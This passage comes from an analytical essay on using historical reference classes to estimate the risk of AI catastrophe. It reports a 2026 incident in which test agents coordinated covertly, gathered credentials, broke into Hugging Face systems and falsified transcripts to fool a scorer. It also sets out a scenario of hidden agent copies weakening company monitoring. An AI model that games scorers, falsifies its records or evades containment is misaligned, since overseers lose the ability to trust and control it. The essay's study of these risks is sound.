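Much of OpenAI's account supports them. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested the model with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI's usual monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on the original tests. The test was also badly suited to agents that rarely give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks,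 and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. One team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know what it meant.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) places the attack in a longer history. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that very complex systems will produce accidents even when they are managed flawlessly. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread far faster than he intended, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators stopped it by working through the night and telephoning people they knew. The first computer emergency response team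 was founded soon afterwards.

The Morris worm is a good precedent for premise 3 because it escaped its maker's control, did limited damage, and led people to build better defences. According to the essay, those defences took until about 2005 to mature, and there may be less time now.

But misconfiguration explains only why the barriers failed, not why the software kept trying to get past them. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the system that agents had been using as a message board, which erased their messages. By 8 July, the agents had made another message board, whereas a faulty wire stays fixed once it is repaired. Morris had also written every instruction his worm followed, including the faulty one, but nobody wrote the plan to attack Hugging Face.

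Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they expect controlling it to make up a growing share of human work. The hundredfold reduction is good evidence that ordinary safeguards can do a lot. But their reply is partly a recommendation, and in July one of the leading companies had not followed it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the tool view "deeply wrong" and points out that people will routinely give computers goals.

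The July agents were mostly working on goals that people had given them. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting passwords and access for the group. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own tasks to help others cheat.

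The evidence shows software choosing harmful ways to reach a goal it was given. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems have lasting goals of their own. The choice of harmful methods is enough to matter for premise 3, because a person no longer has to decide on each harmful act.

### Instant copying

A power station takes years to build, but once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. Every copy has the same flaws, so thousands can fail at the same time. If someone steals the model, or it escapes, nobody can be sure of recalling every copy.

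Software has always been easy to copy, and the Morris worm copied itself. Since computing belongs to the reference class and has caused no catastrophe under the narrow rule, copying alone can't make AI an exception. The combination of copying and the ability to plan may be new. The worm's copies all followed the same instructions, while the July agents divided up the work and built on one another's discoveries. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

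The swarm was less formidable than its size suggests. Its agents duplicated work and came into conflict over shared machines, and OpenAI says it was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". The investigators also say they can't tell how much of the cooperation helped the agents and how much distracted them.

The number of copies is likely to grow. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, with AI making up most of it. The AI workers would need chips and electricity, and a defender of the tool view can point out that people own the data centres and can switch them off. That does limit copying, as long as people know which copies are running.

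Copying helps defenders too. A company can correct a model once and update every copy it runs, whereas a carmaker has to find and repair each car with a faulty brake. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first detected the July break-in with the help of AI, then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Copying therefore makes both good and bad outcomes more extreme, but the bad ones matter more for catastrophic risk because a defence has to work nearly every time.

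### AI that does AI research

The third protection was that electrical engineers had time to study an accident and write a rule before the technology changed much. If AI systems take over the research that improves them, a dangerous system could arrive before anyone has learned to control its predecessor.

According to a report from a July 2025 meeting, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 443* (2026), human oversight of AI research "would likely decline" as AI did more of it. Faster progress would also make it harder for researchers, executives and governments to notice problems and intervene.

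Technologies have helped to improve themselves before. Engineers used machine tools to make better machine tools, and they have used computers to design computers for decades. But people still decided what to build and judged whether it worked, which kept improvement to roughly the speed at which people work.

The laboratories' figures suggest that this is starting to change. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

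OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it describes as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set its priorities.

The companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent. There is no agreed way to measure such things. Clark's *Import AI 448* (2026) describes a paper from the University of Oxford and GovAI, an AI governance research centre, that proposes 14 measures.

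Even if the figures are right, they don't show a self-sustaining loop. Suppose one round of AI-assisted research adds 10 points to some measure of research ability, which allows the next round to add 8, the next 6.4, and so on. The total gain would never exceed 50 points. The loop sustains itself only if each round adds at least as much as the last. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* describes roughly the case of shrinking gains. It accepts that AI is making AI research much easier, but argues that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

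A calculation from Anthropic's own figure gives a similar impression. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and the other 74 per cent went at its old pace, the whole would go 1/0.74 times as fast, or about 35 per cent faster. The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, because the work that Claude leads still takes time and supervision.

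Independent checks have found weaknesses in the part of research that is hardest to measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

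A self-sustaining loop should also speed up overall progress. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is fast but steady. This is not yet a strong test, because Claude's share of research leadership has grown mostly in the last six months and any effect would take time to appear in finished models.

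People might also miss the effect when it came. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a "bearish" scenario in which automated research greatly speeds up progress, but most of the public and its politicians don't notice at first, and commentators call the idea empty hype.

For now, people choose the research questions and judge the answers, so the view of AI as a tool fits AI research reasonably well. But the trend toward less human direction weakens the comparison with electricity. If it continues, the record of past technologies could be a fair guide to the AI of 2026 but a poor guide to systems that might arrive only a few years later.

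### Working against safeguards

Almost every electrical safety measure has relied on electricity doing nothing to defeat it. A current does nothing to stop a fuse from blowing, and engineers who tested a switch could assume that it would behave the same way after they left the room. If an AI system behaves well only when it is being tested, its developers will draw the wrong conclusion from the test, and the trial and error that made electricity safe will no longer work.

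A few earlier hazards have adapted to human precautions. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and insects to pesticides, although in these cases the target adapts, not the technology. The Morris worm erased traces of its activity and imitated ordinary programs, but only because Morris had programmed it to.

Training can favour evasion, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files, inspect systems and probe the limits of tools became more common during one training run, and the run then reinforced these attempts. That run contributed to the model behind most of the July attack.

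The July records also contain direct evidence of tampering. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, the logs of what each agent did. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agent had falsified part of the record so that it appeared to have run one command when it had run another.

The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In every case they saw, the agent was trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents left their written reasoning untouched, which is how the investigators could tell what the agents were doing. But a person reviewing an agent's work would read the same logs, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler changes. They had to leave much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable.

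Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks leading agents will probably be able, within six months, to set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. The group might weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could gain control of the development of future AI. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

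The essay describes the path to catastrophe more concretely than most, but its percentage is an impression, because we have no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. The later steps would also require successive models to keep to a shared aim for months. The July agents kept to theirs for a few days and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have tried to hide if they had been focused on human investigators instead of the scorer, and that the next warning may be less visible.

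A simpler explanation, from a commenter on the essay, is that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that hiding information can help with that. This seems right, but it isn't very reassuring, because if concealment helps with many kinds of task, it could appear in many kinds of system without anyone intending it.

Proponents of the tool view reply that people can build safeguards that don't rely on the system's cooperation. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning during tests and training that involve tools, and it has isolated its test environments more strictly. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The safeguards may still work, but unlike electricians working with wiring, the people who maintain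 them will have to keep improving them against the systems they contain.

### What happens to exchangeability

An informed observer would not treat AI as exchangeable with steam, electricity and computing, because these differences make AI look more likely to end in catastrophe. AI's ability to work against safeguards weakens exchangeability most, because it undermines the process that made earlier technologies safe. Its ability to act without instruction is the next most important difference. Automated research would matter a great deal if it became self-sustaining, but the evidence so far is against that. The ability to copy AI systems matters little by itself, but it increases the risk from each of the other differences.

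All four differences raise the estimate for AI above the class average. But software is easy to correct and monitor, which lowers the estimate, and the July tests suggest that this effect can be large. It probably doesn't cancel out the other four, because it depends on companies applying safeguards consistently, and the incidents happened where they hadn't.

How much AI's differences from earlier technologies matter depends on the catastrophe being considered. Whether AI would act without instruction makes little difference to the risk that a criminal will use it to make a pathogen, since the criminal supplies the intention. The differences bear directly on the risk of permanent loss of human control, and computing is the only earlier technology that comes close to sharing them. One past case without a catastrophe is almost no evidence about that risk. Laplace's rule of succession puts the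 risk for the next case at one in three, but that figure comes mostly from the rule's prior.

A forecaster who still wants to start from all 24 technologies can adjust the resulting estimate for AI's differences. If they judged that these differences triple the odds of catastrophe, an estimate of 2 per cent from the Jeffreys prior would rise to about 6 per cent, and one of 0.04 per cent from the Beta(0.01, 1) prior would rise to about 0.12 per cent. The factor of three is invented, and no incident so far shows what it should be. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes the 2026 incidents as a loss of control over AI agents but says they did no significant damage. The incidents are evidence that AI has features that earlier technologies lacked, but they don't show how often those features lead to catastrophe.

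## Other reference classes and the numbers they give

Someone who thinks that AI's ability to plan and act sets it apart from steam and electricity could start from a class whose members also plan and act, such as animal species or companies, rather than start from those technologies and adjust. In his 2023 study, Freitas-Groff collected several of these alternatives and put a number on each, which makes it the most explicit attempt so far to show how the choice of class changes the answer.

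The table gives his estimates of the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction within fifty years. Each class contains several estimates, which he averaged, giving less weight to those that overlapped or seemed less plausible.

| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| More intelligent species | Share of other species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 0 and 67% | 6.69% |
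| Threatening past inventions | Inventions that an observer might have feared, none of which caused extinction | 0.6% and 6.3% | 3.94% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 and 58.5% | 2.29% |
| Known extinction threats | Calculated risks from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0 and 0.056% | 0.0054% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The Jeffreys prior gave 2.0 per cent for the 24 general-purpose technologies, which is close to the figure for defective products.

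### The arrival of a more intelligent species

Freitas-Groff gives this class the most weight. People who worry about AI often compare humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. He adds that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. If any capable agent has reason to gather resources and protect itself, intelligent animals should behave that way too, and we can check their effect on other species.

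About half of the species of megafauna, very large animals such as mammoths, died out after humans arrived. The loss was 67 per cent when counted by genus, the next level up in biological classification. But humans are the only intelligent species known to have caused such losses. Averaging the losses caused by each of the eight species of great ape lowers the figure from 50 per cent to 6.25 per cent, and averaging over all 450 primate species lowers it to 0.11 per cent. He also includes forecasts of how many living mammals will die out and the effect of introduced mammals on island birds.

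Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so he has to decide how fast AGI would act. He gives some weight to AGI being as slow as a biological species, in which case the fifty-year risk is roughly zero. He gives the rest to AGI doing as much in fifty years as humans have done in their whole history, because it would do as much computation. His summary gives the resulting average as 6.69 per cent, but the chapter on species gives 8.24 per cent for the same quantity.

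Whether to divide by 1, 8 or 450 matters far more than that discrepancy. Dividing makes sense if apes and humans are comparable cases and humans happened to be the destructive one, but much less sense if the damage starts only above a level of ability that other apes never reached. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. This counts against a simple rule that the more intelligent species takes over, but it is also what we would expect if there were a threshold. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans, the exception, are also the most intelligent species, so the danger from AGI could be greater than his average.

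The causes of these extinctions help to show whether AI belongs in the class. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains in *Base Rates for Catastrophe* that most predators never wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and, if they become rare, the predators starve and the prey recover. But humans ate many kinds of food, so they could keep hunting a species that had almost disappeared. They also hunted in coordinated groups and reached places where the animals had not evolved alongside them. Freitas-Groff reports that 62 to 80 per cent of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 per cent in Africa and Eurasia.

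On this account, a species is in most danger from a newcomer that does not depend on it. AI systems currently depend on people to make their chips, run their power stations and repair their data centres, much as a predator with only one kind of prey depends on that prey. This dependence would protect people only until machines could do the work themselves.

The class may exaggerate the risk. According to the evidence review that Steinhardt follows, climate change contributed to many of the extinctions and probably caused most of those in Eurasia, so humans weren't responsible for every loss in Freitas-Groff's figures. People also have some influence over how AGI turns out, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans developed. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking the figures are too low, because an AI's absolute level of intelligence should matter as well as its lead over us,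 especially if it can improve itself.

### Inventions that someone might have feared

Economists chose the 24 general-purpose technologies for their effect on growth, and the list includes many that nobody would have expected to end the world. Freitas-Groff built a better class for judging danger by going through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picking those for which he could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe.

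He counted the threatening inventions in three ways: by broad category, by individual invention, and by estimating what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly call extinction risks and applying that share to the past. He then put each count n into the formula 1/(2n + 2), which comes from the Jeffreys prior. His fifty-year results of 5.0, 0.6 and 6.3 per cent correspond to about 9, 81 and 7 past inventions. AGI therefore looks about eight times as dangerous if it counts as a new category of threat rather than as one more invention.

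Freitas-Groff says these figures should perhaps be treated as an upper bound. The formula starts from an average risk of 50 per cent and leaves out everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived. The result depends almost entirely on the prior. With nine categories and no extinctions, the Jeffreys prior gives 5 per cent, while the Beta(0.01, 1) prior gives 0.1 per cent.

Choosing which inventions to include also takes judgement. We know that none of them killed everyone, so it is hard to tell how frightening each would have looked to a sensible person at the time. Leaving out an invention that now seems harmless shortens the list and raises the estimated risk.

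### Known threats, faulty products and AI incidents

The class of known extinction threats gives by far the lowest figure. Freitas-Groff includes it for two reasons. First, the case for extinction from AGI rests mostly on argument, so AGI belongs among the things people have argued could kill everyone. Second, extinction is hard to cause by any means, because almost everyone has to die at around the same time, and the risks from other causes give some idea of how hard it is.

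He nevertheless expects the figure to be too low for AGI. Something pursuing a goal might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. The class is also skewed because he admits only threats with some empirical estimate of the risk. This favours natural hazards with a long record, and humanity has already survived a long exposure to those. AI has no record comparable to the one for asteroids. As *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains, astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids hit because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency.

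Freitas-Groff tried to make a reference class from a database of AI incidents. He fitted several standard statistical curves to the number of deaths per incident and extended them to eight billion deaths. Some curves gave a risk of zero and others gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None passed a test of fit, because so few incidents had killed anyone. The average risk is 0.07 per cent over fifty years, but he considers this class uninformative about extinction.

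Product defects are well documented, but it is hard to say which defect corresponds to a catastrophe. Manufacturers or regulators recall 58.5 per cent of car models within fifty years of production, and 8.2 per cent because of a fault that could kill. Regulators withdraw about 1.4 per cent of new drugs on safety grounds. The estimated chance of dying from a defect in a given piece of meat is much lower, at about 1 in 5 billion. The class average of 2.29 per cent combines all of these.

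Recalls also become more common when a society cares more about safety, so a high recall rate can be a sign that the system works. A carmaker can recall a car after the first accident, but there is no equivalent for extinction. Freitas-Groff regards this class as the second least informative, after AI incidents. Someone who believes any serious flaw in a superhuman system would be fatal might give this reference class more weight.

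### Two ways to average the same estimates

Freitas-Groff's overall probability of extinction within fifty years is 3.75 per cent by one method of averaging and 0.032 per cent by another. Both methods use the same classes, but the results differ by a factor of more than 100.

The higher figure is the arithmetic mean, an ordinary weighted average. The lower one comes from the geometric mean of the odds. He converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes their geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product), and converts the result back into a probability.

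Two of his figures show why the methods diverge. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean of 6.69 per cent (species) and 0.0054 per cent (known threats) is 3.35 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.20 per cent. If the lower estimate were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric result would fall to 0.02 per cent. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimates, while a very low estimate can lower the geometric mean by as large a factor as a very high one can raise it.

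The better method depends on what the estimates represent. If a forecaster thinks that one of two classes is the right guide to AGI but has no idea which, the risk has an even chance of being 6.69 per cent or 0.0054 per cent, so the forecaster's overall probability must be the arithmetic mean. If the two figures are instead rough measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is more sensible.

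The dispute over AI looks more like the first case. People disagree about whether AGI would resemble a new species or an ordinary hazard, and averaging the logarithms of their answers doesn't describe what either side believes. On this view, someone who gave the species class a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise thought the risk was zero, would still have to accept a risk of about 0.7 per cent. But with an arithmetic mean, a class that implies a high risk can dominate the result even if the forecaster had little reason to include it.

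Very small numbers cause a different problem for the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff's list of threats includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, which one source gives a yearly probability of 1 in 10^660. If that entry had a twentieth of the weight within its class, it alone would shrink the geometric mean by a factor of about 10^33. An estimate of zero would make the mean zero. He avoids this by replacing zeros with the next lowest estimate, which is reasonable, but the geometric result then depends partly on how he treats numbers that nobody could measure.

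The same difficulty arises when researchers pool opinions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

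### How much AI might control

Freitas-Groff separately estimates AGI's share of humanity's resources, which he calls "takeover". These estimates average 15.7 per cent over fifty years by the arithmetic method and 25.8 per cent by the geometric one.

He gives three reasons why these are so much higher than his estimates for extinction. First, AI already looks capable of taking over much of the work that people do. Second, humans and their organisations, his examples of superior intelligence, have acquired enormous shares of the world's resources. Third, several inventions have transformed society, although none has caused extinction. The estimate for transformation based on the record of inventions, about 14 per cent, therefore relies less on the prior.

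Freitas-Groff treats companies and governments as a kind of superhuman intelligence because they combine many minds. US government spending is about 44 per cent of GDP, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets by one measure. He doesn't use this class to estimate the risk of extinction. He considered using a forecast that 90 per cent of minority languages will die out, but decided against it because much of the loss would come from people being absorbed into larger groups, which isn't like extinction.

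Companies and governments also consist of people, so it is hard to say what an organisation controls that its members don't. Their dependence on people probably also explains why they are safer than their power suggests, since a company that killed everyone would have no staff or customers. An AGI that relied on automated factories and power stations would not have that reason for restraint.

These estimates are rougher than the ones for extinction. Freitas-Groff gives an average of 30.5 per cent for the share of the economy that AI would run, which is lower than all the estimates he averaged. A weighted average can't be lower than all its inputs, so the weights probably contain a mistake, and correcting it would raise the takeover figure. The average also mixes shares of resources with the probability of a transformation, as he acknowledges.

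A more basic problem is that a technology can do work without controlling it. Software already handles most of the world's payments, but banks decide what it does. If AI did a third of all work under human instructions, that would count towards Freitas-Groff's takeover figure even though humans were still in control. The 16 to 26 per cent therefore measures how important AI could become, and only part of it represents risk.

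### Events that killed many people

Steinhardt defines his reference class by the harm rather than the cause. He looked for events that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population in less than a decade and found 11 since 1500. The published version, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, gives a base rate of about 2 per cent a year for these events and about 0.2 per cent a year for events that kill 10 per cent of the population.

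The second rate, 0.2 per cent, is partly an extrapolation. The only events on his list that killed more than 10 per cent are the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Counting them directly over two thousand years would give 0.1 per cent. He noticed that catastrophes ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as common, and 0.2 per cent follows from that pattern.

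If these rates held, the next fifty years would have about a 64 per cent chance of at least one event that killed 1 per cent of humanity, and nearly a 10 per cent chance of one that killed 10 per cent. The rates show that large catastrophes are fairly common in history, which is easy to miss in a list of inventions. But these probabilities cover every cause, so they don't show how much AI would add.

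Every event on the list was a war, a famine or an epidemic. Steinhardt writes that no technology has caused a catastrophe of this kind, which supports premise 2 under the narrow rule for counting harm. Under the broad rule, the sailing ship contributed to at least one of the 11 events, the Mexican smallpox epidemic of 1520.

Steinhardt then asks what the causes of these disasters, and of the extinction of species, have in common. He finds that a cause needs a way to reach a global scale. Climate shifts and similar natural events start out large. Diseases and invasive species copy themselves, and armies and states coordinate many people. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, and developers could train it to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. It could also put people out of work and so cause political unrest, which has often preceded famine and war.

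He expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5 per cent chance of a 10-per-cent catastrophe in the next 25 years. The 5 per cent comes from the historical rate, but the 10 points are his own judgement. The shared features give him a reason to adjust upwards but don't determine the size of the adjustment.

### Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

The best-known comparison with weapons comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in 2023. Its signatories, who included many prominent AI researchers, called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

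Schneier, one of the signatories, soon wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think AI could cause extinction. He had signed because he put AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket" and thought AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics do. Someone can accept this claim about priorities without believing that the history of nuclear weapons predicts what AI will do.

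Others use the comparison to argue for international agreements. A June 2026 Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, defends the comparison on the grounds that AI might also do great harm. It proposes a disarmament treaty between the United States and China, though the columnist thinks attempts at regulation will most likely fail. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a legal duty to regulate AI, cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

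AI resembles nuclear weapons in some important ways. Rival states compete to develop it, partly in secret, and it could make the worst possible war worse. But a bomb can't copy itself, and building one requires scarce materials that inspectors can track. States have also kept nuclear weapons under armed guard since 1945. The absence of nuclear war since then is evidence about a dangerous technology under strict control, so it would be a poor guide to one that companies sell to anyone with an internet connection.

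Engineered pathogens are closer to AI in several ways. A pathogen copies itself, a small group could release one, and nobody can recall it afterwards. It can also escape by accident. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, though anthrax rarely spreads between people. This is a better precedent for a laboratory losing control of an AI system than anything in the history of electricity. The comparison fails in other respects, because a virus can evolve but can't plan, and few businesses would suffer if governments banned dangerous viruses.

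The class is nearly useless as a source of probabilities. Freitas-Groff lists a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million that nuclear war will cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a yearly risk of about 1 in 90,000 that biological terrorism will kill eight billion people. Over fifty years, these come to 0.0025 and 0.056 per cent. Baum's formula for records without failures gave about 0.4 per cent a year for the nuclear age, which is about eight thousand times Freitas-Groff's yearly figure for nuclear war. Treating nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens as two cases without an extinction would give 25 per cent by Laplace's rule, but almost all of that comes from the prior.

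The comparison is more useful for choosing precautions. It suggests controls on access, inspections and agreements between rival states. People can judge whether those would work for AI without first agreeing on a probability.

### More recent estimates

Since 2023, most new figures for AI risk have come from opinions or constructed scenarios. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, says there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe and no historical data to base one on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds no close analogies and builds its scenarios from four component probabilities. It also reports forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, where the mean estimate in March 2026 was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Toby Ord's estimate in 2020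 was about one in six, with AI contributing around 10 percentage points.

The essay *Precedents for the unprecedented* describes thirteen ways in which artificial superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with historical precedents. These precedents can show that a kind of failure is possible, but they don't provide a base rate unless someone also counts the similar cases in which nothing went wrong.

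The newest figure comes from Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which posed the question from the 2023 survey of researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and the overall estimate was about 10 per cent. The models were trained on human writing, including arguments about this very question, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 241 independent forecasts would be.

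## How the choice of class is defended and attacked

Freitas-Groff could put the risk of extinction from AGI anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined his reference classes. Philosophers have known since the nineteenth century that one case can have a different probability in each class it belongs to. They call this the reference class problem, and nobody has found a general solution.

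### One case, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. One of his examples is John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but a doctor would give John Smith opposite advice depending on which one he relied on.

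AI, like John Smith, belongs to several reference classes. It is a general-purpose technology, a kind of software, a product that rival companies are racing to sell, a possible weapon and perhaps a newcomer more intelligent than humans.

The best-known advice, which the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave in 1949, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. Thorn reports in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that philosophers still widely accept it. For example, a vet who knows the rate of fleas among all dogs and among dachshunds should use the dachshund rate for a dachshund, because it reflects more of what the vet knows about the animal.

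Insurers can follow this advice because they have records of millions of drivers. They can narrow the class to drivers of a certain age in a certain city and still have plenty of cases. For anything unusual, narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases. *Multitudinous outside views* gives the example of estimating Kim Jong Un's chances of staying alive when he was 37. Men in North Korea have a life expectancy of 68, but few of them live as he does. His family is a closer match, but it supplies only a brother who died at 46, a father who lived to 70 and a grandfather who lived to 82. Dictators of small countries with nuclear weapons are closer still, but there have been hardly any.

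A new technology is an extreme case of this. The narrowest class that contains AI might be technologies that can plan, copy themselves and help design their successors. AI is the only member of that class, and its outcome is what we are trying to predict.

Reichenbach's advice also fails when two classes overlap and nobody has data on the overlap. For example, John Smith's doctor may have no records of Englishmen with tuberculosis. On the usual view, the doctor can then draw no conclusion. Thorn disagrees for cases where the forecaster has accurate frequencies for both larger classes, but nobody has such frequencies for catastrophes caused by new technologies or by more intelligent species.

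The problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. If two computer models give different predictions about which patients will return to hospital, the hospital can check what happened to those patients and correct the worse model. This requires many outcomes, so it can't help with a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

### A problem for every account of probability

The reference class problem most obviously affects frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief, which many forecasters think avoids the problem.

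On the classical account, someone has to choose how to divide the possibilities into equally likely cases. On the logical account, a probability is how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which depends on how one describes the evidence. On the propensity account, a probability is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features define the set-up.

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the reference-class problem if they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. But then one person can put the risk from AI at 0.04 per cent and another at 20 per cent without either being mistaken. Hájek objects that such a permissive account leaves it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. If subjectivists add rules about how beliefs should follow the evidence, they face the reference-class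 problem again.

Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat the probability for a single patient as a degree of belief. Devanesan replies that this misses the real difficulty, because the doctor still has to decide which objective facts should determine the belief.

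Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The probability of catastrophe given that AI is a general-purpose technology may be low, and the probability given that it is a more intelligent newcomer may be high, without contradiction. But he concedes that this doesn't tell people which probability to act on. Both Premise 4 and any high estimate of the risk depend on an answer to that question.

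### Reference class tennis

The dispute over AI and reference classes took its present form on LessWrong in about 2009. One contributor argued that even a poorly chosen reference class predicts the distant future far more reliably than detailed reasoning. The contributor said that the many past predictions of a new world, good or evil, had all been wrong, and so had all beliefs in nearly all-powerful beings. The contributor therefore gave superhuman AI a very low probability and invited others to name a class that would support a higher one.

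Other contributors pointed out that the Industrial Revolution had created a new world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks it will probably destroy humanity, offered the reference class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which has an equally bad record. He called this sort of exchange **reference class tennis**, in which each side responds to the other's reference class with a different one and neither explains why its own is preferable.

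Yudkowsky thinks reference classes work when a forecaster has a dozen or so past cases and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. His standard example is Christmas shopping. In 2002 the psychologist Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked one group of people to describe in detail when, where and how they would do their shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, who gave only a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Each year's shopping is much like the last, so last year's finishing date would have been a better guide than a detailed plan.

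Yudkowsky thinks forecasts of AI don't meet this condition, and people favour different classes. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares AI to the farming and industrial revolutions and expects many AIs to compete in the economy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it to other technologies that have improved exponentially and expects it to benefit humanity. Yudkowsky says that with a hundred classes available, choosing one amounts to assuming the conclusion.

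Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model combination and adjustment*, quotes Hanson's argument that it is "way too easy" to invent new theories and concepts. People soon find out if a new concept is useless for explaining a familiar subject, but not if it is about the distant future. Hanson concludes that people who think about the future should use concepts that have already worked on more familiar subjects. When Yudkowsky accused him of believing in one true analogy, Hanson replied that he prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has found useful in related work.

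Hanson's rule gives a reason for preferring one class to another, so it goes beyond reference class tennis. It favours general-purpose technologies over Dossier's list of past panics, because economists have worked with the concept for about thirty years. But they have found it useful for explaining growth, so the rule supports using it to predict AI's effect on productivity much more than to predict extinction.

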